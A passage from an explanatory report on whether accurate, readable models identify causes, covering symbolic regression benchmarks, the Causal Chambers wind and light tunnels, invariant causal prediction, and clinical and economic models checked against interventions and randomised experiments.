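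Agents that can analyse the data themselves do better. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents write and run their own tests on a candidate formula before submitting it. On twelve problems from LLM-SRBench, these agents recovered more equations than PySR, LLM-SR, the earlier agent SR-Scientist, or an otherwise identical system that could not run tests. Training also helps. In *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 148,000 generated equations. It outperformed traditional numerical methods on their own benchmark in both accuracy and similarity of form.

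Most of these systems ran on small or inexpensive language models, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. There is no reason to think they couldn't recover longer formulas from clean data.

### Why accurate formulas can be wrong

The quadratic in the coffee example has an R² of 0.997 over the first 20 minutes. At 40 minutes, it predicts that the coffee will be 56 degrees above room temperature, when the true figure is 1 degree. Many formulas can closely match the true one over a limited range, so a program that searches by reducing error can improve only slightly by replacing a wrong formula that already fits well.

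A term can also matter to science without having much effect on the data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the two differ by about 0.05%, so measurement errors of 0.1% would hide the log x term.

Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared many programs on SRSD in *MOSAIC-SR*. In their own program, a neural network drafts several possible formulas, which the program then repairs by searching. The table gives results for the 30 easiest equations, where "accurate" means an R² above 0.999. The last column gives results with one to three irrelevant inputs added to the data.

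| Program | Accurate | Recovered | Recovered with irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBP-GP | 87.3% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| uDSR | 100.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| PySR | 66.7% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 96.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% |

The figures for PySR and uDSR come from the original SRSD paper, so newer versions of these tools may do better. SBP-GP predicted accurately on most problems but seldom found the formula, so the two measures can differ widely. MOSAIC-SR predicted accurately on 53.2% of the 50 hardest equations and recovered 34.8% of them.

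In *SymbolicArena*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 15 programs. The most accurate program scored 78 out of 100 for predicting new data from the same range, but only 42 for the form of its equations, with partial credit allowed. The best score for form was 48, and the two programs that used language models scored 36 and 40.

Recovery is therefore the better test for anyone who wants to interpret the formula. But recovering the formula that generated the data identifies causes only if the data were generated in a suitable way.

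### Benchmark data as a perfect experiment

In all these benchmarks, the designers choose how to sample the inputs. Hua and colleagues draw them from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution. SRSD samples each variable from a physically realistic range, on a logarithmic scale so that the data cover several orders of magnitude. For its generated formulas, ERBench uses a program to find ranges in which each formula is defined, avoiding division by zero, for example. It then draws points from a random mixture of uniform and Gaussian distributions. A computer calculates the output from the formula, sometimes adding noise.

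This is the data a scientist would get from a perfect experiment. A random number generator sets the inputs independently of anything else that might affect the outcome, so observing an input at some value is equivalent to setting it to that value. The designers also supply every variable in the formula and label the outcome, so the program cannot treat an effect as a cause. A few problems, such as the 14 Strogatz equations, take their inputs from simulated motion, in which the variables change together, but even these problems include every variable.

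Recovery benchmarks contain no confounding because their designers compute the outcome from the inputs they supply. A test of confounding could follow the earlier example, in which Z affects both X and Y but X has no effect on Y. The designer would generate all three variables, delete Z and ask for the effect of X. Without such tests, a program could recover all 1,000 ERBench formulas and still mistake a correlation produced by a hidden common cause for a causal effect.

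The irrelevant inputs in SRSD come closest to such a test, and they reduced PySR's recovery rate from 60% to 20%. But they should be easier to reject than a confounded variable, because a confounded variable, such as a barometer reading, does improve the forecast.

### Turning sampled equations into causal scores

Other benchmarks score the causes directly by comparing the causal arrows a program finds with those in the simulation. *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026) adapts symbolic regression to find these arrows. It uses time series in which each variable may depend on its own earlier values and those of the other variables.

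For each variable, the program samples equations that predict it. The probability of sampling an equation falls exponentially with its description length, so an equation that is 3 nats shorter than another is sampled about 20 times as often. The causal score for an arrow from X to Y is the share of the sampled equations for Y that contain X at any delay. The analyst then draws an arrow wherever the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

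Using many equations avoids relying on a single one when several fit about equally well. But the score only measures how consistently X appears in equations that predict well. Interpreting the score as evidence of a cause requires further assumptions.

Guimerà and colleagues assume that each variable is a function of earlier values of its causes, plus Gaussian noise that is independent across variables and times. They state conditions under which the scores approach 1 for true causes and 0 for everything else as the data and the number of sampled equations grow. The true equation must be among those the program can write and must have a nonzero prior probability, the noise must be finite, and the sampler must be able to explore all the equations.

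The assumption about noise rules out hidden common causes. Unrecorded influences become part of the noise, so an unrecorded cause of two variables would generally make their noise terms related. Suppose a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer one day and brings a storm the next, and the data include the mercury level but not the pressure itself. The previous day's mercury level would appear in nearly every good equation for storms. Its causal score would approach 1 even though mercury doesn't cause storms, and more data would make this wrong result look more certain.

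Guimerà and colleagues motivate their method with Mooij and colleagues' theorem about differential equations, but that theorem can't justify a causal reading of equations that merely fit the data.

### Results when the assumptions hold

In their first test, X affects Y but Y does not affect X:

xₜ = 3.4xₜ₋₁(1 − xₜ₋₁²)exp(−xₜ₋₁²) + noise

yₜ = 3.4yₜ₋₁(1 − yₜ₋₁²)exp(−yₜ₋₁²) + 0.5xₜ₋₁yₜ₋₁ + noise

The program found the right arrows and delays from 2,000 observations at all four noise levels. The scores were close to 1 for true links and close to 0 for the rest, except that the score for the link from X to its own past fell to 0.74 at the highest noise level. The two highest noise levels were above the threshold beyond which no method can identify the exact formula. Finding which variables belong in an equation can therefore be easier than finding the equation.

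The program recovered the formula better with moderate noise than with very little. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.04, X stayed in such a narrow range that the program found only a good approximation. At 0.4, X varied more widely and the program recovered its formula exactly.

They then used CauseMe, a public collection of simulated time series with a leaderboard. They chose seven datasets of varying length with 3 to 10 variables, including linear systems, chaotic systems and versions with strong noise. They used three metrics to measure how well the scores separated true arrows from false ones. Compared with the top 20 entries for each dataset, their method came first in 13 of the 21 combinations of dataset and metric, and second in another four. This is strong evidence that symbolic regression can find causes in simulated systems like these, but the comparison was not designed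 to test what happens when a common cause is missing.

### An ecosystem in which the wrong causes predict better

Guimerà and colleagues chose their last test because it breaks some of the method's assumptions. It simulates an ecosystem with four variables: sunlight S, air temperature T, plant productivity P (the carbon plants take in) and respiration R (the carbon the ecosystem gives off). Sunlight affects temperature and productivity, temperature affects productivity and respiration, and productivity affects respiration. In the table, the subscript −1 means the previous day's value. The table shows the true equations without the noise and the absolute values that keep P and R from going negative.

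| Outcome | True equation | Recovered equation |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.8T₋₁ + 0.02S | 0.82T₋₁ + 0.84P − 0.023T₋₁R |
| P | 0.2P₋₁ + 0.002TS | 0.000011 × (620R + ST) × (P₋₁ + R − 2R₋₁ + T + 64) |
| R | 0.3R₋₁ + 0.9P × 0.8^(0.12(T − 15)) | 0.32R₋₁ + 1.3P × 0.97^T |

The respiration equation is almost exactly right, since the true version multiplies out to 0.3R₋₁ + 1.34P × 0.974^T. The other two equations contain wrong causes. The temperature equation leaves out sunlight and includes productivity and respiration, which are effects of temperature. The productivity equation includes respiration, which is an effect of productivity.

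These errors would matter to anyone who used the equations to plan an intervention. If a fertiliser raised productivity by 10 units and respiration stayed the same, the recovered equation would predict that the air would warm by 8.4 degrees, but the temperature in the simulation would not change.

Yet on fresh data from the same simulation, the recovered equations predicted better than the true ones. The simulation's readings are daily, and causes can act within a day. Today's productivity therefore already reflects today's temperature, so productivity helps to estimate temperature.

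A rough calculation for a day with sunlight of 280 shows how much productivity helps to predict temperature. The true causes of temperature predict it with an error that has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Productivity contains 0.002 × 280 × T = 0.56T, where T is temperature, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the part due to the previous day's productivity and dividing by 0.56 gives a second estimate of temperature, with an error of 3/0.56, or about 5.4 degrees. The two errors are independent, so the best weighted average of the estimates has an error of about 3.7 degrees. The true equation can't match this because it contains only causes, which carry no information about the day's random fluctuation in temperature.

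The minimum description length rule therefore worked as intended, accepting longer equations because they shortened the code for the data by more than they added to the code for the equation. When the candidate inputs included effects of the outcome, finding the best predictive equation was no longer the same as finding the causal one.

The equations also didn't give the method an advantage in finding causal arrows. A linear Granger test, which checks whether one series improves a linear forecast of another, matched or slightly beat symbolic regression on one of the three metrics under all four kinds of noise. Symbolic regression adds an explicit equation for each variable, but two of the three equations it returned here had the wrong causes.

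### Testing what the equations leave unexplained

Guimerà and colleagues then checked the equations without using the true ones. They tested whether each equation's residuals were independent of every input, using a measure that can detect curved as well as linear relationships. To judge significance, they shuffled the data 1,000 times to see how strong a relationship would appear by chance, and corrected for the number of tests.

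The temperature and productivity equations failed, with every input related to the residuals (p ≤ 0.0124). The respiration equation passed, with no p-value below 0.202. In this case, the test flagged exactly the two equations with wrong causes.

The temperature equation might fail because its errors vary with sunlight. In the true equation, the residual is the day's random fluctuation, which is independent of sunlight and of the previous day's temperature. In the recovered equation, the error depends on how accurately temperature can be estimated from productivity. That estimate has an error of 5.4 degrees when sunlight is 280 and 15 degrees when it is 100. Productivity is higher on sunny days, so the size of the residuals can also vary with productivity.

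Guimerà and colleagues present the test as a check on the form of an equation, and it can't show much more than that. An equation with the right causes would still fail if its curve were wrong. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a causal reading, but passing is only weak support for one, because an equation with the wrong causes can also pass. For two linearly related Gaussian variables, for example, the reversed equation passes.

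### Agents that can run experiments

A program that can intervene needs these assumptions less. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places language-model agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations determine the properties of crystals. The agents study earlier records, can experiment on one crystal, and then predict another crystal's resonant frequency. They must also state which properties cause which. Every trial uses new equations, so the agents cannot answer from memory.

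With six variables and only the earlier records, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of trials. It scored only 0.47 on the causal arrows, where 1 means it found every arrow and added no false ones. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, but its arrow score rose to 0.80. Part of the gap between its predictions and its arrow score without experiments is unsurprising, because the agent needs only the equation for frequency to make its prediction, while the score covers the arrows between all the properties. Still, an observer who saw only the predictions would have picked the agent with the less accurate account of the causes.

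*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five companies on a similar task. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome, using a budget for observations and randomised experiments. In simulations with linear relationships, the success rate rose from 17% with the smallest budget to 78% with 125 times that budget. With nonlinear effects on the outcome, it rose from 10% to 73%.

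The agents had more trouble designing experiments than interpreting them. If X affects M and M affects Y, then changing X changes Y, and an agent may wrongly conclude that X is a direct cause. To test whether it is, the agent has to change X while holding M fixed. In the linear simulations, agents ran such controlled experiments only at the largest budget, and then in only 15% of trials. When Liu and colleagues supplied data from well-controlled experiments, a mid-range model found the right causes in 14 of 15 simulations, compared with 9 when the same amount of data came from experiments without adequate controls.

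These simulations have no hidden variables, so observation alone could also have been enough. Liu and colleagues found that in 80% of the linear trials with stored observations, the agents already had enough data to identify the direct causes but never calculated the estimate, which a regression of the outcome on all the variables would have provided. If the simulations had hidden a common cause, that regression could have given the wrong answer, but an experiment that randomised X would still have measured X's total effect on Y.

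## Physical test rigs and readable models under real interventions

In a simulation, the programmer decides which variables exist and how the noise behaves. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two small laboratories that a computer can run without supervision, so that they could test methods on real measurements whose causes they already knew.

### Two tunnels with known causes

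The wind tunnel has an intake fan, an exhaust fan, a hatch that opens to the outside and several barometers. In the light tunnel, a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines through two polarisers, which dim the light depending on the angle between them. Sensors measure infrared and visible light before, between and after the polarisers. The computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41, including sensor settings such as exposure time.

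Gamella and colleagues drew a causal diagram for each tunnel from physics and experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X while holding everything else fixed can change later readings of Y. To test an arrow, the computer set X to one of two values at random, waited, recorded Y and repeated this many times, as in a randomised trial. Every arrow in the light tunnel's standard diagram had a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. In the wind tunnel's, all but one had a p-value below 0.0001. The exception was the exhaust fan's effect on the intake barometer (p = 0.082), which they tested on a windy day in Zurich, when the outside pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals and the fan's effect was only a few pascals.

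A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because an effect may be too small to detect. The tunnels also have hidden common causes, such as the weather outside, which shifts all the barometer readings together.

### Recovering two laws of physics

Some of the relationships in the tunnels follow short, well-known formulas, which makes them a natural test for symbolic regression. Malus's law gives the brightness after both polarisers:

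brightness = a × cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + b

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the polarisers' angles, and b allows for the light that leaks through when the polarisers are at right angles. With the lamp at full brightness, this formula has an R² of 0.99. The other test used Bernoulli's principle, which implies that the difference between two barometers' readings in the wind tunnel grows with the square of the air speed. That formula is simpler, but the measurements are much noisier.

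Gamella and colleagues gave 1,000 observations of each system to a neural network from 2022 that proposes formulas directly from data. They ran it five times with different random starting points. On the real data for Malus's law, the five runs returned different formulas with similar R². On synthetic data, made by fitting Malus's law to the real measurements and adding Gaussian noise, all five runs found the right formula. For Bernoulli's principle, the formulas varied on both real and synthetic data.

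The contrast for Malus's law suggests that the network depends on details that simulations leave out. One such detail may be a slight difference between the true and recorded polariser angles, which can arise because the motors turn the polarisers without feedback.

This test used only one method, the network E2E, which is weak by current standards and recovered almost none of the formulas in ERBench. Malus's law needs only about five operations, so a better program may well recover it from the same measurements.

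The variation among formulas matters less here than it would in observational data. Because the computer set both angles, an accurate formula also predicts the effect of turning a polariser. A wrong formula could still mislead a physicist about how polarisers work, or about angles outside the tested range.

In *EML-CD*, Asanuma (2026) later analyzed the Malus data with a method that searches for causal arrows and attaches a formula to each. The method assumes that the causes' contributions add, so that brightness = f(θ₁) + g(θ₂). No such formula can express Malus's law, because it would require the brightness at angles (0°, 0°) plus the brightness at (90°, 90°) to equal the brightness at (0°, 90°) plus the brightness at (90°, 0°). In the tunnel, the light is bright at the first two settings and dark at the last two.

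With small formulas, the method found a third of the true arrows, and two thirds of the arrows it reported were correct. With larger formulas, it found none. A version that could combine two variables in one formula found half of the true arrows, but half of the arrows it reported were wrong. Asanuma removed the false arrows by counting a variable as a possible cause only if someone had directly set it. This restriction uses information about the experiment that the measurements alone don't contain, and the restricted version again found only a third of the true arrows.

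### Regressions when someone changes the settings

The tunnels also allow a direct test of how a readable model performs under intervention. Gamella and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict the reading of the first infrared sensor, which measures the light before it reaches the polarisers. One regression used the lamp's red, green and blue settings, which are causal parents of the reading. Another added the visible-light reading from the same position, and a third used only other sensors' readings. They fitted each regression to 100 observations, then tested it on 1,000 new observations from the same conditions and 1,000 from each of several experiments that changed the lamp, a polariser or a sensor's exposure time.

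The regression that used only the lamp settings was the most stable across the experiments. The regressions with other sensors were more accurate under the original conditions but did worse when an experiment disturbed those sensors, directly or indirectly.

The visible-light reading helps predict the infrared reading because both respond to the lamp. If someone lengthens the exposure of the visible-light sensor, its reading changes but the infrared light stays the same. A regression that relies on the visible-light reading will then predict a change in the infrared reading that doesn't happen, just as the storm formula wrongly predicts a change in the weather when someone pushes the mercury down.

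Opaque models can fail in the same way. Gamella and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the wind tunnel's hatch position from pressure curves. The network failed when they doubled the number of barometer readings averaged into each measurement, though the new curves looked almost the same as the old ones.

A regression with the right variables can predict the effects of interventions better than much larger models. Bai (*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, 2026) used both tunnels to test pretrained forecasting models, large neural networks that predict a time series from its past and from planned values of other variables. In the wind tunnel, Bai asked how the pressure would respond to a change in the intake fan's power. The computer had varied the power of both fans at random, so a regression on all the data gives the true effect. But over a short stretch, the power of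 the two fans often drifts up or down together by chance, which confounds their effects.

A linear regression without the exhaust fan's future power as an input used the intake fan's power as a proxy for it. The resulting bias matched the theoretical prediction based on the correlation between the fans, and it disappeared when Bai supplied the missing input. The pretrained models predicted only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect in the wind tunnel and 0.6 to 0.8 times in the light tunnel, with or without this information. Further training on simulated experiments raised the wind tunnel figure to about 0.7, but led to predictions of 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect in the light tunnel.

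### Using stability to find causes

If regressions on causes stay stable when other things change, an analyst might work backwards and use stability to find the causes. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method in 2016, called invariant causal prediction. It requires data from several settings, such as different experiments or different hospitals, and works as follows:

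1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether a single regression fits all the settings, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every set that passed.

The method assumes that the outcome depends on its causes in the same way in every setting. Anything else may differ between settings, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its predictors, and that the regression has the right form. Under these assumptions, the true set of causal parents passes the test, apart from statistical errors, so any variable that appears in every passing set belongs to the true set. If the test wrongly rejects a stable set 5% of the time, the method reports a false cause at most 5%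 of the time.

The first example of confounding in this report, X = Z + U and Y = bX + 2Z + E with Z unrecorded, shows how changes between settings can expose a problem. When U has variance 1, the slope of Y on X is b + 1. In a second setting where U has variance 3, the slope is b + 2/(1 + 3), or b + 0.5, so X fails the test. If b is 0, the distribution of Y is the same in both settings, so the empty set passes and the method correctly reports no causes. If b isn't 0, no set passes, so the analyst knows that an assumption is false.

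A hidden common cause doesn't always produce such a warning. Suppose the settings are seasons, low pressure is more common in some seasons, and a perfect barometer drops exactly when the pressure is low. A storm follows a drop with probability 0.9 in every season, so the mercury passes the test. The empty set fails because storm frequency varies by season. The method therefore reports that the mercury causes storms. Only a setting in which someone moves the mercury would correct this.

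### Invariance with limited data

Stable predictors need not be causes, and causes need not be the best predictors. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes of Y and two effects:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and each noise term have variance 1. An analyst fits regressions in one setting and uses them in another, where something has raised X₁, X₂ and X₃ by an extra amount t. The table gives the average squared error in the new setting.

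| Predictors | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The regression on all four variables is the most accurate when little has changed, but it becomes less accurate than the regression on the two causes once t exceeds about 2.4. Adding only X₄ to the two causes makes the regression more accurate and leaves it equally stable, because nothing has disturbed X₄, but that stability doesn't make X₄ a cause of Y.

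Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake by reporting only the variables that all the stable sets share, but it can therefore miss causes. If the analyst's original data come from two settings that differ only in X₁, every set containing X₁ passes, and the method reports X₁ alone. That result is correct but incomplete, and a regression on X₁ alone predicts badly when X₂ changes, as the first row shows. Kostin and colleagues say that in practice the method often reports few or no causes. They also note that on realistic benchmarks, ordinary models trained on all the variables frequently predict better than methods based on invariance.

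Their own method uses a few observations from the new setting to choose among the candidate regressions. They prove that if two candidates' errors differ by Δ, choosing reliably takes a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ, and that no method can do fundamentally better. In the example, the errors in the last two rows differ by 0.83 when t is 3 but by only 0.02 when t is 1.3, so choosing between them takes about 40 times as many observations when t is 1.3. Knowing which relationships are stable is therefore most useful when the new setting is very different from the old one.

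Kostin and colleagues tested this in the light tunnel, again predicting the first infrared sensor. They used 10,000 observations from each of three settings to find the stable sets, then changed the exposure time of the visible-light sensor beside it. Regression on all the variables had the largest error. Regression on the variables that invariant causal prediction selected did better, and their own method had a low error with only a few observations from the new setting.

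They had less success with a biological system. They measured the activity of ten genes in human cells, under normal conditions and in three experiments, and tried to predict one gene's activity from that of the other nine. Invariant causal prediction rejected all 512 possible sets of predictors. They attribute this to the many unobserved variables that affect several genes at once.

### Searching for the whole diagram

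Gamella and colleagues also tried three methods that look for every arrow in a causal diagram. One used only observations from the light tunnel, and another also used data from interventions. Both found the strong, linear effects of the lamp on the sensors, but had difficulty with the polarisers and some small lights beside the sensors, whose effects are weak. The third method used time series from the wind tunnel. It missed most arrows and did about as well as random guessing, although it was designed for this kind of data.

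The polarisers are hard to detect partly because the effect of turning one depends on the angle of the other. If the second polariser's angle is equally likely to take any value over a half turn, then the difference between the two angles is too, whatever the first angle is. The first angle alone then gives no information about the brightness, even though turning that polariser can make the light go from bright to dark. A method that tests variables one at a time would miss this effect, and so would a linear regression on both angles.

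Newer methods have the same trouble moving from simulations to real data. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared classical methods, neural networks and pretrained models on 1,200 simulated systems and on public real datasets. The rankings changed substantially across kinds of data, and no method was best everywhere.

### From a tunnel to a hospital

Gamella and colleagues intend the tunnels as a sanity check. A method that fails there, with accurate sensors and plenty of data, has a weakness that may also matter elsewhere. But some failures are specific to the tunnels. Few drugs act like a pair of polarisers, so a linear method that misses the polarisers' effect might still detect a drug's benefit if it rises steadily with the dose.

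Success in a tunnel is harder to extend to a hospital or an economy. Gamella and colleagues could check their diagrams only because the systems are small and a computer can reset them at any time. In most of the tests, the computer also set the controls without regard to the outcome, whereas doctors choose treatments based on how ill a patient is, and governments change taxes based on how the economy is doing.

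In one configuration of the wind tunnel, the computer continuously adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant. If the hatch opens and the pressure starts to fall, the computer changes the fans' power to compensate. The records then show the fans' power changing while the pressure hardly moves, and someone who fits a regression to them could wrongly conclude that the fans have no effect on the pressure. A doctor who raises the dose whenever a patient's blood pressure rises produces similar records. Because the experimenters know the true effect of the fans, they can measure a method's error on such data.

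Analysts can't use a tunnel to find out how strong the confounding is in a particular set of hospital records, or whether the records include the variables needed to remove it. Comparing hospitals doesn't settle this either, because they may differ in quality of care and therefore in how survival depends on treatment, which would violate the main assumption of invariant causal prediction. The closest equivalent to the tunnel experiments is a randomised trial of the same treatment in similar patients.

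## Medical and economic records compared with experiments

In a few cases, researchers have been able to check a model of medical or economic records against a randomised trial or against knowledge of how hospitals treat patients.

### The asthma term in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.) But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project chose logistic regression because a less accurate but readable method had found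 the rule that Lipton discusses, that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which explains the lower risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to one of the project's datasets. It is a generalised additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of variables:

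log odds of death = baseline + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms of the form g(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each f is a curve, and each g is a heat map. On 4,352 patients held out of the training data, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Making the model readable therefore did not make it less accurate than the random forest.

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, have a lower risk because they get more care and get it sooner.

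### What an edit can repair

Because the model adds up separate terms, an expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the others. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model of the same records in which asthma lowers the predicted odds of death by 20%. If a patient's predicted risk would be 10.9% without the asthma term, which is the average risk in the data, the term lowers it to 8.9%.

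That is safer, but the hospital still needs to know the patient's risk if not admitted. The records cover only people who were in hospital, so they don't show how asthma patients fare at home. Caruana and colleagues say the risk there would be much higher. An expert who redraws the term has to get its new value from another source.

The edit also leaves other effects of treatment in the model. Wheezing is one of the 46 variables, and if wheezing patients also get more intensive care, the wheezing term may be too low as well. Retraining the model without asthma could make this worse by shifting some of the asthma effect onto related variables. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn against interpreting the curves causally, because adding or removing a variable and retraining would change the curves of correlated variables.

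Advocates of readable models can fairly claim this case as a success. The pattern was probably in the neural networks too, but people found it only because another method produced it as a rule. However, the rule looked wrong only to people who already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The explanation about intensive care also came from outside the model, and Caruana and colleagues did not test it.

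The same model may also contain a misleading term that agrees with medical opinion. Blood urea nitrogen (BUN) is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Caruana and colleagues found low risk below 30 mg/dL and higher risk from 50 upwards, and judged this consistent with medical knowledge. In the same records, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk climbs steeply between 30 and 40 and then stays level until 80. They think doctors treat patients differently once BUN is that high. If so, the curve understates the danger of untreated high BUN, as the asthma term understates the danger of asthma. But the curve still rises with BUN, as a doctor would expect.

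Whether such a term needs repair depends on the model's purpose. In the talk slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls this a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer only needs to predict deaths under the usual care.

### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues use the influence of treatment on such curves as evidence about the treatment. Doctors often act on round numbers. Two common scores for intensive-care patients, for example, have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL of creatinine, another sign of failing kidneys. A patient's biology presumably changes little between 3.4 and 3.6, so if the death rate changes abruptly there, the likely reason is that doctors treat patients differently above and below 3.5.

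Suppose that near some cut-off 12% of untreated patients die and 8% of treated ones, and that doctors treat 20% of the patients just below it and 70% of those just above. The death rates on the two sides are then

just below: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.2%

just above: 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 8% = 9.2%

Dividing the 2-point drop in mortality by the 50-point rise in the share of patients treated gives the treatment's true effect, a 4-point reduction. The mortality curve shows only the drop, so the analyst needs treatment records to find the rise in the share treated.

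This calculation assumes that patients just above and just below the cut-off are alike in everything except their treatment. Economists make the same assumption in a regression discontinuity design. This assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that a model includes every confounder, because it concerns only patients near the cut-off. It fails if something else changes at the cut-off. Caruana and colleagues saw the risk of death from pneumonia jump at about age 67 and suggested that retirement might be responsible, by changing people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor early.

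Lengerich and colleagues look for jumps by fitting each curve with decision trees, which can represent a sudden step that smoother methods would blur. They then compare how well the step and a straight line drawn across it fit the data. They also test for peaks, where risk first rises and then falls as a measurement gets worse.

Lengerich and colleagues applied both tests to three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, collected over about three decades. Steps in mortality at ages 50, 55 and 60 had faded in the later records, but one at 80 remained. For creatinine, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and lower above 5. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. They suggest that more patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from this therapy.

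The peaks are weaker evidence than the steps. To attribute a peak to treatment, an analyst must assume that risk would otherwise have kept rising, but the peak could have other causes. Some patients with very high creatinine may have been on dialysis for years and be fairly stable, while a patient with a level of 4 may have kidneys that are failing quickly. A step is also ambiguous, since the rise in deaths at age 80 could mean that doctors start something harmful at that age or stop something useful. Lengerich and colleagues say that confirming a causal link will take prospective studies. Their method is a good way to choose what those studies should test.

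### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In the asthma case, the danger was that a hospital would act on a misleading term in the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that acting on a prediction can harm patients even when the prediction is right and matches what doctors believe.

In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The table adds invented numbers, with half the patients in each group.

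| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, 10 more patients in every 100 die, yet the model's AUC goes up, because withholding treatment from the patients with the worse outlook makes their outlook even worse. A centre that monitored only the AUC would consider the policy a success.

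A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those people will have fewer heart attacks. Their outcomes will then differ less from everyone else's, and the model's AUC will fall.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 50% of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% do survive. Checking calibration in the radiotherapy example would reveal that something had changed, since only 30% now survive in one group. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A useful model therefore has to lose its calibration, and we can't tell from that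 loss alone whether patients are better or worse off.

Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, but the problem also arises outside it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out a form of life support for patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. If the treatment later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records will not show the improvement, because none of them get the treatment.

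The radiotherapy model is very easy to read. It has one input, and an oncologist would agree that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous. But it doesn't estimate how much each group gains from treatment, which is a causal question. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate this gain directly. To test whether a model helps, they suggest randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

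### Regressions against a job-training experiment

Economists have a well-known test of whether regressions can replace such experiments. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave up to 12 months of work training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, people who had been addicted to drugs and women on welfare. It randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, began by using the experiment to measure the effect of training on earnings. The estimated gain for men was $886 a year, with a standard error of $476.

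LaLonde then compared the same trainees with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), instead of with the control group, as an economist without an experiment might have done. Each estimate in the table is the coefficient on training in a linear regression, in dollars of 1978 earnings. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reprint the full set.

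| Variables held fixed | Experimental controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Age, schooling, race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Age, schooling, race, 1975 earnings | 802 | −2,119 | −1,102 |
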